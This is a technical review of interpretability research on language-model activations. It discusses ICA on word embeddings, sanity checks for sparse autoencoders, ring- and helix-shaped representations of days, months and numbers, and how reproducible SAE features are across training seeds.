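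Sparse features in random directions can give a kurtosis near 3 across the network's coordinates, even though each feature has heavy tails along its own direction. OrthoAdam's value of 3.0 therefore shows only that any sparse features in the model don't line up with the residual stream's coordinates in a way this measure can detect.

A direction in a causally identified subspace may lie close to an outlier coordinate. Activations along that direction could then be unusually large for reasons that have little to do with the variable the researcher swapped. Measuring the angle between a proposed axis and the outlier coordinates would show whether they are close. A more demanding test would be to retrain the model with a rotated optimizer and look for an axis with the same effect.

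Axes favoured by the optimizer may still be units of computation. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025), DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett trained small two-layer networks to separate two classes of points in a plane. With the original data, Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best possible one, while gradient descent learned a straight line. After they rotated the data by less than six degrees, Adam learned a straight line worse than gradient descent's. Adam's coordinates therefore affected what the network computed. In a large model, they might similarly lead the network to put separate computations on separate coordinates, but only interventions could show whether it had.

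### Independent components of word embeddings

ICA doesn't depend on the network's own coordinates. Several researchers have applied it to word embeddings, which represent each word by one vector. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) used embeddings from fastText, a simple model trained separately on text in each language. After ICA, the words with the largest values on an axis often shared a theme, such as first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants or meals.

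The next step was to reorder the axes to find the best match between languages. Correlations between the first 100 English axes and their Spanish counterparts indicated a strong match, and a word and its translation tended to have large values on corresponding axes.

ICA starts from random values, so it can return different axes on different runs. To find axes that recurred, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (*Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, 2024) ran ICA several times on each language's embeddings and clustered the results. They then used statistical tests to decide which axes corresponded across languages, because the earlier work had not verified the correspondence.

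A match between separately trained embeddings is better evidence than heavy tails in one network, because an accident of one training run would be unlikely to appear in the others. The match suggests that the axes reflect something the datasets share, most likely the subjects people write about, since texts in every language mention plants, meals and countries. This supports the idea that ICA can find recurring sources in language data. But a source of the data need not be a unit of computation, and word embeddings leave out most of the computation in a language model, where the vector for a word also depends on its context.

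### Sparse autoencoders against random directions

SAE features often have descriptions that sound convincing. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* whether the usual tests can distinguish learned directions from mostly random ones.

They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. The data had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, and the features were active independently, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 directions and set its target number of active features to 20. They counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

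When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

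The features are independent and non-Gaussian, and no two point along the same line, so the theorem on overcomplete ICA guarantees that the data's distribution determines all 3,200 directions. The SAEs still didn't find them, even though they reconstructed the data fairly well.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, mainly at layer 12, and compared them with three restricted versions. In the "frozen decoder", the writing directions are fixed at their random starting values and everything else is trained. In the "frozen encoder", the reading directions are fixed instead. In the "soft-frozen decoder", the writing directions are trained, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

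The soft-frozen version came closest to normal SAEs. With 160 active features per token, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE of the same type. Another language model wrote descriptions of BatchTopK's features and used them to predict where the features were active, with 88% accuracy for soft-frozen features and 90% for normal ones. On RAVEL, the benchmark for changing one fact about an entity without disturbing others, the soft-frozen version matched or outperformed the normal SAE.

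However, the "soft-frozen" restriction still lets a direction move substantially toward a real feature during training. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach about 0.6 with any particular target (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The good scores show that SAE directions can pass these tests without being exact, but not that random directions work equally well.

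The fully frozen versions are better evidence on that point, but their results were mixed. In one comparison, a single feature from the frozen decoder predicted concepts such as sentiment or topic with 70% accuracy, the same as a single feature from the trained SAE. With 73,728 random directions to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance. But the version with a frozen decoder explained only 58% of the variance, and the version with a frozen encoder 60%, compared with 85% after full training. On RAVEL, the frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62, while the normal SAE scored between 0.72 and 0.74. Since a method that changes nothing scores about 0.5, learning the directions clearly helped with interventions.

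So the fact that an axis has a readable description or predicts a concept is weak evidence that it is one of the network's own features. The RAVEL result is stronger evidence, but it comes from changing a chosen set of SAE features together, so it shows that training improves the directions as a set, not that each one is a separate variable.

Korznikov and colleagues searched the whole residual stream, and the ICA studies used whole word embeddings, so neither approach tests the axes inside a subspace that an intervention has already identified. A direct test would use ICA or an SAE to choose axes within that subspace, swap the activation components along them one at a time, and compare the effects with those from random rotations of the same subspace. If the chosen axes separated the effects on a fixed list of tasks much better than the random ones, activation statistics would provide information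 about the computation that the original intervention couldn't.

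## Circular and curved representations

In some language models, the activations for the seven days of the week form a ring in calendar order. The ring lies in a plane, and any two perpendicular axes in that plane describe it equally well, but neither axis has an obvious meaning by itself. If some causally identified subspaces contain no feature directions, the planes containing rings like this are the most likely examples.

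### Features that don't split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition of a feature that has several dimensions and no smaller parts. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a point in *k*-dimensional space to each input in some set, and call it active on those inputs. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two groups, *a* and *b*, that meet one of these conditions:

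1. The groups are independent, so *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
2. The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, and in one of them it has fewer dimensions because *b* is constant. An example is a code for dog breeds that gives each breed its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition.

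Even for a reducible feature, the definition may not determine which axes to use. In the earlier example of two sources that are always active together, the active points are the corners (±1, ±1). The original axes meet condition 1, while the diagonals meet condition 2.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the conditions with two graded measures. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between *a* and *b* over all rotations:

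$$S(f) = \min_R I(a;b).$$

It is zero if some rotation makes the groups independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line (or, in more dimensions, a hyperplane):

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,c} P\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. For seven equally frequent points evenly spaced on a circle, the lowest mutual information is about 1.95 bits. A line can pass through two of the points, so the mixture index is at least 2/7, or 29%. Engels and colleagues classed a synthetic feature with a mixture index of 64% as a likely mixture. Both indices measure degrees of reducibility, so classifying a feature as irreducible requires choosing a cutoff.

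### Rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

To search for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues started from trained SAEs. They expected an SAE to describe a ring with many similar directions, so they looked for groups of such directions:

1. Cluster the SAE's decoder directions by how closely they align.
2. Rebuild each activation using only the directions in one cluster.
3. Project the rebuilt points onto pairs of principal components, and either inspect them or compute the two measures.

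"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" sorts about 25,000 directions in GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. Three of these contain rings for days of the week, months and years of the 20th century, which rank 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a score combining two measures of irreducibility. An inspection of about 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B found rings for days and months, but no other clearly irreducible features. It is unclear whether such features are rare or the method misses them, for instance because most have more than two dimensions.

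The rings usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured an overall intensity that set the ring's radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

### Calendar arithmetic

To test whether models use the rings, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", which amount to addition modulo 7 and modulo 12.

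| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the rings but almost always fails the tasks, so finding a ring doesn't show that a model can calculate with it. For the other two models, the team intervened on the activation at the starting day or month:

1. Reduce the activations to their top five principal components and fit a linear map from these to a circle, with day *j* at angle 2π*j*/7.
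2. On a new run, replace the circle coordinates with the ideal point for a different day.
3. Set the rest of the activation at that token to its average over all the prompts.
4. Measure how far the logits move from the original answer towards the answer for the new day.

In early layers, this intervention had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components and leaving the rest alone. The experiment is good evidence that position on the circle is enough to direct the calculation, because the replacement point came from a formula rather than another run, and averaging removed most other information about the original day from that token.

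The circle found through the SAE also worked in layer 8 of Mistral, where it moved the logit difference to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted circle. A more negative number means a stronger effect. When the team applied both layer-8 circles to layer 6, the SAE's circle still reached −2.32, but the fitted circle had almost no effect, at 0.03. These results make it less likely that the plane is just a product of fitting a map to the task.

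Finally, they moved the activation to points throughout the plane, including points well inside and outside the ring. In layer 5 of Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

We can use this result to predict what single-axis swaps would do. If Monday is at angle 0, its coordinates are (1, 0) and Thursday's are (−0.90, 0.43). Copying only Thursday's first coordinate into Monday's activation gives (−0.90, 0), which is halfway between the angles for Thursday and Friday. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees and make the same swap, the result has an angle of about 290 degrees, closest to Sunday. Neither swap changes a recognizable part of "Monday" while preserving the rest.

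### Why statistics fail on a ring

Suppose that text mentions the seven days equally often and that they lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. Along an axis at any angle φ, the coordinate is *y* = cos(θ − φ), where θ is the day's angle. Its average is zero, its average square is 1/2 and its average fourth power is 3/8. The excess kurtosis is therefore

$$\frac{3/8}{(1/2)^2} - 3 = -1.5$$

in every direction. The same is true of twelve months on a circle. In both cases the distribution is clearly non-Gaussian, but a search for extreme kurtosis has nothing to find. For the seven days, every average of a product of up to six coordinates is the same on any rotated axes, so looking at slightly more complicated moments doesn't help.

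The average L1 norm of the days' coordinates on two perpendicular axes varies only slightly with the angle of the axes, between 1.268 and 1.276. It is lowest whenever an axis passes through one of the days, so seven pairs of axes are equally good. ICA theory gives no reason to prefer one pair either, because the two coordinates are not independent for any pair.

The symmetry would be imperfect with real text. If people mention Friday more often than Tuesday, kurtosis may differ between directions and an algorithm may return specific axes, but those axes would come from the dataset rather than the network.

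The arithmetic has the same symmetry. Adding β days turns the plane by β sevenths of a full circle. If *R*_β is this rotation and *Q* is a rotation to new axes, then

$$Q^{-1}R_\beta Q = R_\beta,$$

because rotations of a plane can be done in either order. The rule for adding two days therefore has exactly the same coefficients in every rotated pair of axes. Except for half turns and full turns, each new coordinate also depends on both old coordinates.

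The mathematical operation has this symmetry, but the network may carry it out less symmetrically. Engels and colleagues traced the calculation to the feed-forward blocks, whose nonlinear neurons could respond along particular directions in the plane. Their definition of irreducibility can't rule this out because it uses only the distribution of activations. They also considered a definition based on whether the subspace can be split without changing performance on a task, but didn't adopt it as their main one because it requires choosing the prompts in advance.

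### Numbers on a helix

Numbers are a more mixed case. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark described number representations in language models as helices and used them to explain addition. A helix combines movement around one or more circles with movement along a line. Suppose that a model represents the number *n* by

$$\left(n,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{100}\right).$$

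Adding one to a number moves its point 36 degrees around the period-10 circle and 3.6 degrees around the period-100 circle. Because these angles differ, the planes of the two circles are the only planes within the four circular dimensions whose points all stay in the same plane at each step. If the periods were equal, both circles would turn by the same angle, and many other planes would also keep their points.

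The sine and cosine axes inside each plane depend on where we start measuring the angle. If we measure the period-10 angle from 3 instead of 0, both axes turn by 108 degrees and the helix stays the same. The line for *n* doesn't depend on this choice. Adding 100 returns both circles to the same point, so the entire change lies along one direction, which we can identify as the writing direction for size. A circle with period 2 would also reduce to one axis, which would encode whether the number is odd or even, because the cosine alternates between +1 and −1 while the sine stays at zero.

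This subspace would contain some meaningful axes and some planes with no preferred axes. Looking for statistically independent parts wouldn't reveal this structure, because a number's position on the period-100 circle determines its position on the period-10 circle. We separated the two planes by considering what happens when the number increases. To show that a network also uses them separately, a researcher would have to intervene on one plane at a time. For example, copying only the period-10 plane from 51 into 38 might make the network behave as if the number were 41, the closest number to 38 that ends in 1.

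### Curved sets in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for more of these shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a line, curve or surface, though they acknowledge that real activations may not meet the strict definition. They varied one property at a time in simple prompts and projected the activations onto principal components.

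| Property | Shape they report | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | Circle | 420 |
| Year | Helix | 199 |
| Colour | Paraboloid (a bowl-shaped surface) | About 900 |
| Temperature | Line | 150 |
| Age | Line | 99 |

They then steered the model along the shapes by dividing each property into bins, averaging the activations in each bin and moving in small steps from one average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot", or of successive days, changed smoothly along the way. The words also appeared in the expected order, which suggests that the model uses position along the path. The smoothness is less informative, because a small change to an activation usually causes a small change in the output. The experiment doesn't show that the path itself is special, since each step ends at the average activation for inputs with a known value.

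### Capturing a curve or tiling it

An SAE can describe a curve in two ways. In the first, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, one small group of directions spans the subspace containing the curve and reconstructs every point on it. A circle takes two directions. They prove that an idealized encoder achieves capture if a suitable group exists, the reconstruction error is small and no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. For a circle, every pair must have a cosine similarity below 1/3 in absolute value. The theorem concerns only the span of the two directions, so it doesn't single out particular axes within that plane.

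The alternative is tiling, in which different directions respond to different parts of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues divide tiling into shattering, where the parts hardly overlap, and dilution, where many redundant directions are active at once.

The L1 penalty encourages tiling. Suppose an SAE has *n* evenly spaced directions in the plane of a circle of radius 1 and rebuilds each point from the two nearest directions with nonnegative coefficients. The average sum of the coefficients is

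$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

| Directions | Average L1 cost |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 1.006 |
| Unlimited | 1.000 |

Four directions already allow perfect reconstruction, so adding more helps only by lowering the penalty. Engels and colleagues saw this in SAEs trained on an artificial circle. When an SAE had ten directions, they spread around the circle and only some were active on each point.

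Bhalla and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark to see when capture occurs. It had 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, placed at random in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 directions and varied the number that could be active at once. Capture was best with about four active directions. Allowing fewer broke the manifolds into pieces, and allowing many more led to dilution.

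SAEs trained on Llama's activations mostly showed dilution. Adding directions kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold long after their number exceeded the dimension of its span. On the helix of years, some features were active for every tenth year, while others responded to a particular decade. Someone who examined only one feature of the first kind could reasonably describe it as "years ending in 4" and miss the helix it helps to represent.

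Bhalla and colleagues grouped the directions afterwards by fitting an Ising model, which estimates whether two features tend to be active together or exclude each other after accounting for all the other features. On the synthetic data, the groups matched the true manifolds. In Llama, these estimates separated the features for colours, days and temperatures much better than the similarity of their decoder directions did. Engels and colleagues clustered features by that similarity, which is a weakness because directions that span or tile the same shape need not be similar. However, the Ising groups are also unreliable when features respond to several shapes.

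### How tiling can use up a dictionary

Larger SAEs may make the problem worse. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat training as choosing how many directions to assign to each feature. They assume that the *i*-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and that using *n* directions for a manifold leaves a loss proportional to *n*^−β.

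If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the SAE. If β is less than α, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

where *N* is the number of directions. The SAE keeps reducing its loss by dividing common manifolds more finely, at the expense of rare features. In a simulation with α = 0.5, a much smaller β, one common manifold and otherwise one-dimensional features, an SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

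Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs are in this regime, since nobody has measured the true frequencies of features or the shapes of most manifolds. When they let the points vary in distance from the origin as well as in direction, the loss stopped improving early and their SAEs did not tile the manifold. The rings in GPT-2 also vary in radius, but the SAEs in Llama still divided the years and weekdays among many features, so variation in radius doesn't always prevent tiling.

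### Dictionaries of blocks and quadratic forms

An autoencoder can learn planes or larger subspaces directly instead of reassembling them from single directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows why single directions are inefficient. If only one direction may be active at a time, reconstructing a circle of radius 1 to within 0.1 takes 16 directions, and reaching 0.01 takes 158. If two may be active, a basis of the plane is enough for perfect reconstruction. The paper also proves that, for points spread uniformly over a circle or sphere, adding another direction to a complete basis lowers the L1-penalized loss if the penalty isn't too large.

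Their alternative, SASA, groups the directions into blocks, here with six directions each. For each activation, it selects the blocks with the largest coordinate vectors and applies no sparsity penalty inside them. A separate penalty limits the effective dimension of the product *DE*, where *E* is a block's encoder and *D* is its decoder.

In an idealized case with one feature spread uniformly over a sphere, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution uses one block and recovers the feature's subspace. The product *DE* is then unique, but the axes inside the block are not, just as swapping a whole subspace does not determine the axes within it. Rotating the axes changes neither *DE* nor the length that SASA uses to select a block.

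The team compared SASA with three types of SAE on GPT-2. To test whether a few coordinates could distinguish members of a family, such as the weekdays, they selected either one SASA block or up to six SAE features. SASA identified the member with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the best SAE. However, GPT-2 kept slightly less of its performance when its activations were replaced with SASA's reconstructions (98.7%) than with the SAEs' (99.6% to 99.7%). Written descriptions also predicted the activity of SASA blocks less accurately than that of SAE features (83.2% against 86.3% to 88.4%).

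SASA blocks also affected the output in Mistral 7B. In prompts that called for a month name, removing the month subspace reduced the probability of one from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing the weekday subspace reduced it only to 84.7%. This supports treating the two blocks as separate.

The block boundaries may be wrong in places. One GPT-2 block responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in a different region. That could be a single feature for time, or several features that fit into the block's six dimensions. Changing the block size from six to two also weakened some of the results, so part of the structure depends on the block size, which the researcher chooses before training.

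Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use quadratic functions instead of blocks. Each unit computes

$$z = x^{\top}Wx = \sum_j \lambda_j (v_j^{\top}x)^2,$$

where the vectors *v*ⱼ are perpendicular. A circle needs two terms. If their weights λ are equal, *W* is proportional to the projector onto the plane, which is the same for every rotation of *v*₁ and *v*₂. The unit then measures squared distance from the centre, so it can detect that an activation mentions a weekday but not which one. To learn the day, we have to look at the position in the plane.

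If the weights differ, *W* has two preferred axes, like the long and short axes of an ellipse. The unit weights one axis more heavily than the other, but that is no reason to think that the language model processes them separately.

In the small language model Qwen 3.5 0.8B, units that combined several squared directions reconstructed activations better than units limited to one. Individual units agreed only 15% to 50% between autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties, while the overall subspaces agreed more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested the units by intervention, so these results describe the shape of the activations but don't show how the model uses them.

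### The angle as a coordinate

A ring has a natural coordinate, the angle, even though its plane has no preferred straight axes. Each weekday, for example, has an angle on its ring. A circle spans two dimensions, but one number is enough to specify a position along it. Similarly, the colours in Llama 3.1 8B have hue, which runs around a circle, and lightness. A search restricted to directions can't find an angle because the angle isn't a linear function of the activation.

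The grid experiment in Mistral supports this objection. Changing the angle at a fixed radius changes the day, but changing the radius at a fixed angle mostly doesn't. Changing one coordinate therefore has a simple effect in polar coordinates that it doesn't have on straight axes. If we also require that adding a day always moves the angle by one seventh of a turn, only the starting point and the direction of travel remain to be chosen.

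Some evidence suggests that positions between the days also have meaning. In layer 30 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday on the ring and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. They only plotted these activations, so this doesn't show that the model uses the intermediate angles.

Allowing curved coordinates raises the problem described in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that sufficiently flexible maps could make almost any algorithm fit. An angle is much less flexible than a learned nonlinear map because a fixed formula determines it from a plane and a centre. A researcher could fit the plane on some days of the week, then test whether the formula predicts the effect of moving to the others. If it did, the angle would have better support as a coordinate than any straight axis in the plane.

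## Repeated sparse autoencoder runs on one network

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, so a researcher can retrain it on the same activations with a new seed and check whether it finds the same directions. The language model and any features it has stay the same between runs. A direction that appears in only one run therefore depends partly on that run's starting weights, and we have less reason to call it a feature of the network.

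Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the runs minimise the same loss. In the earlier example with two independent sources, minimising the L1 penalty gives the diagonals instead of the true axes when the sources are active often enough. This would happen with every seed, so the runs would all agree on the wrong directions.

### Matching one dictionary to another

SAE features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,041 in another. Researchers pair them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They either match each direction to its nearest neighbour in the other run, which may give two directions the same partner, or find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) computes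 the one-to-one pairing twice, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. It counts a feature as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

Accidental matches at a cosine of 0.7 practically never happen in the 768-dimensional residual stream of a small model, even though that threshold allows an angle of almost 46 degrees. Cosines between random directions in that many dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.036.

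With enough runs, we can estimate how often each feature returns. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, choose one run as an anchor and compare it with *N* others. Their estimate of the reappearance probability of anchor feature *i* is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\},$$

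where *e*ᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the feature's decoder direction in the anchor run and *e*ⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is decoder direction *j* in run *k*. This is the share of the other runs that contain at least one close match. The nearest-neighbour rule makes little difference here, since one-to-one assignment produced almost the same set of matched features.

Comparing runs means little if they aren't independent. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) say in *Aligned Training* that the archetypal SAE, a design known for its stability, is stable because all the runs shared a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that every SAE in it started from the same seed. They think this probably helped an earlier project match the collection's features between layers.

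### Thirty percent on Llama 3 8B

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. For a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, the two runs shared about 30% of their features. For a block of Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per SAE, they shared 42%. After seven more runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero as more runs were added.

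Many of the unmatched features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. This feature had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with its assigned partner in the other run, which responded to something else.

The Supreme Court feature may be a real feature that the other run missed. If a model has more features than an SAE has directions, each run could find a different selection. Alternatively, the two runs could describe the same region of activation space with different axes. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs overlapped less between runs. If runs differed only because each missed some features, we might expect larger SAEs to overlap more, since they can represent more features. This finding isn't decisive, because a larger SAE may also divide common features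 more finely, and different runs may divide them differently.

Longer training increased the overlap, while allowing more active features per token reduced it. SAEs with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty had more overlap across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activation space in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. Their results support this conclusion about SAEs, but they don't show that no such list exists, because SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different features even when the correct ones are known.

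Nelson and colleagues found that the standard TopK method failed to recover the definite axes in artificial data. They drew 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and made each data point from 40 of them, with positive and negative coefficients. After matching, the directions from two TopK runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.606. Part of the reason is that TopK coefficients are never negative, so the autoencoder needs two opposite directions to represent one true feature. Allowing negative coefficients raised the similarity to 0.935. It reached 0.999 when they also used an encoder that refines its estimate over five steps and added a penalty to keep directions that are active together nearly perpendicular.

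The same changes had much less effect on real activations from Pythia-160M. The similarity was 0.813 for TopK, 0.873 with negative coefficients and 0.797 with every change, even though that last version had the lowest reconstruction error. Of the features active on an input in at least one of two matched TopK runs, only about 40% were active in both. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimization, but they have no true dictionary for a real model to check this against.

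### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and was trained on one billion tokens. They called a feature stable if its reappearance probability was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. Since each run is compared with the 95 others, a stable feature has a match in at least 91 of them and an unstable one in at most four.

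By this measure, 52.2% of the features were stable and 9.8% were unstable. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. This is also the average share of features that match between two runs, so it is the better number to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42%. It is higher partly because the matching rule ignores the encoder, but the models, layers and sizes also differ.

The share of unstable features varied widely in other settings. In a comparison across models, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 21.9% of features were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 and only 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, increasing the number of features from 16,384 to 65,536 raised the unstable share from 6.2% to 46.8%. That comparison also lists 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable for the main GPT-2 setting, so the headline figures are uncertain by at least a few percentage points.

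With more training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off near 8% by 10 billion tokens. All the runs saw the data in the same order. Barez and colleagues list data order as another cause of differences between SAEs, so runs that also varied the order might agree less.

Unstable features tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features, and typical examples were "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings. GPT-5 distinguished stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

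To measure how much each group contributes, the team set the coefficients of either *N* random stable features or 4*N* random unstable ones to zero, then put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. They removed more unstable features because these are active less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable features. The 4*N* unstable features thus account for about 1.6 times as many activations as the *N* stable ones. Removing the unstable features barely reduced the explained variance and only modestly worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable features harmed both much more.

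These results are good evidence that stable features account for most of an SAE's reconstruction. They are weaker evidence that unstable features are unimportant to GPT-2, because they are averages over many tokens. A feature for a rare word fragment could matter a great deal on the few tokens where it is active and still hardly change the average.

Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, leaving most features unstable across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Automatic descriptions of the random network's features could still score highly, so those scores would not have revealed the instability. The SAEs for both networks had the same loss and training procedure, so these alone can't explain the agreement between runs on the trained network. GPT-2 must have learned something that leads separate runs to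 many of the same directions. As with ICA, though, that could be a regularity of the text rather than a unit of GPT-2's computation.

### The region that unstable features share

Although single unstable features rarely return, Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the space they span does. They measured the size of this space by its effective rank. Put the decoder directions in a matrix, let σₖ be its singular values, and divide each by their sum to get *p*ₖ. Then

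$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

If *m* of the singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is *m*. For sets of equal size, the effective rank was 59% to 65% of the full 768 dimensions for unstable features and about 81% for stable ones.

The unstable features occupy a space of roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, which is "low-dimensional" only in comparison with the space the stable features occupy. Any fixed 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space contains, on average, 65% of a random vector's squared length, so some overlap between runs is guaranteed.

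Their tests of overlap go beyond this. They took the leading singular directions of the unstable features in run *a*, formed the projector *P*⁽ᵃ⁾ onto the first *r* of them, and calculated how much of the unstable features *X*⁽ˢ⁾ from another run it captures:

$$\frac{\lVert P^{(a)}(r)\,X^{(s)}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{(s)}\rVert_F^2}.$$

The directions from one run approximated the unstable features of other runs well. The team trained a linear classifier to identify unstable features from their decoder directions, then applied it to a different run. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was nearly the same on the new run and levelled off at about 0.7, whereas labelling every feature unstable would give about 0.2 or less. Unstable features therefore lie in a recognisable region that recurs from run to run.

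Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that the runs use different bases for the same region. But different selections from one large pool of rare features would also span similar spaces. A run has about 1,600 unstable features. If each run drew that many at random from a pool of at least 32,000, any one of them would reappear at most 5% of the time. A pool of that size isn't implausible when the features are fragments such as "Tor" and "wr". The pool explanation also fits the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, in which most SAE types recovered mainly the common features. Alternatively, each run could be tiling a ring or other curved shape at different angles. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable feature comes from an ambiguous basis.

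### Twenty directions in one plane

They did build a case where they knew the cause. Their artificial dictionary has 100 directions in 32 dimensions, of which 80 are generic and 20 lie in a single plane:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} D \\ UV \end{bmatrix}.$$

The 80 rows of *D* are the generic directions. The two rows of *V* span the plane, and each of the 20 rows of *U* gives the coordinates of one direction inside it. Every data point is the sum of eight rows of *W*, each with a coefficient of 1.

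TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 generic directions almost perfectly in nearly every run. The directions learned for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true ones poorly. They still had a low effective rank and spanned spaces that were clearly more alike across runs than chance would produce, so the SAEs had found the plane at least approximately.

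A condition from dictionary learning explains the difficulty. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if the spark is greater than 2*m*, no point has two different descriptions with at most *m* active directions each. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so a dictionary with three or more directions in a plane has a spark of at most 3, and the guarantee covers at most one active direction. With more active directions, the SAE can often replace one combination with another without increasing reconstruction error.

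However, the data can identify the 20 directions, whereas swapping a whole subspace leaves its axes ambiguous. If the eight rows are a uniform draw without repeats, about 34% of the data points contain exactly one direction from the plane. Subtracting the generic directions from such a point leaves the one we want. Gerasimov and colleagues used this to recover some of the directions. They selected points on which an SAE used one unstable feature, added that feature's contribution to the reconstruction error, and sorted the results into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were substantially closer to the true directions than the SAE's own directions were. The procedure relies on knowing that there are 20 directions to find, so it isn't practical for a language model, but it does show that the SAEs failed to use information about the axes that was in the data.

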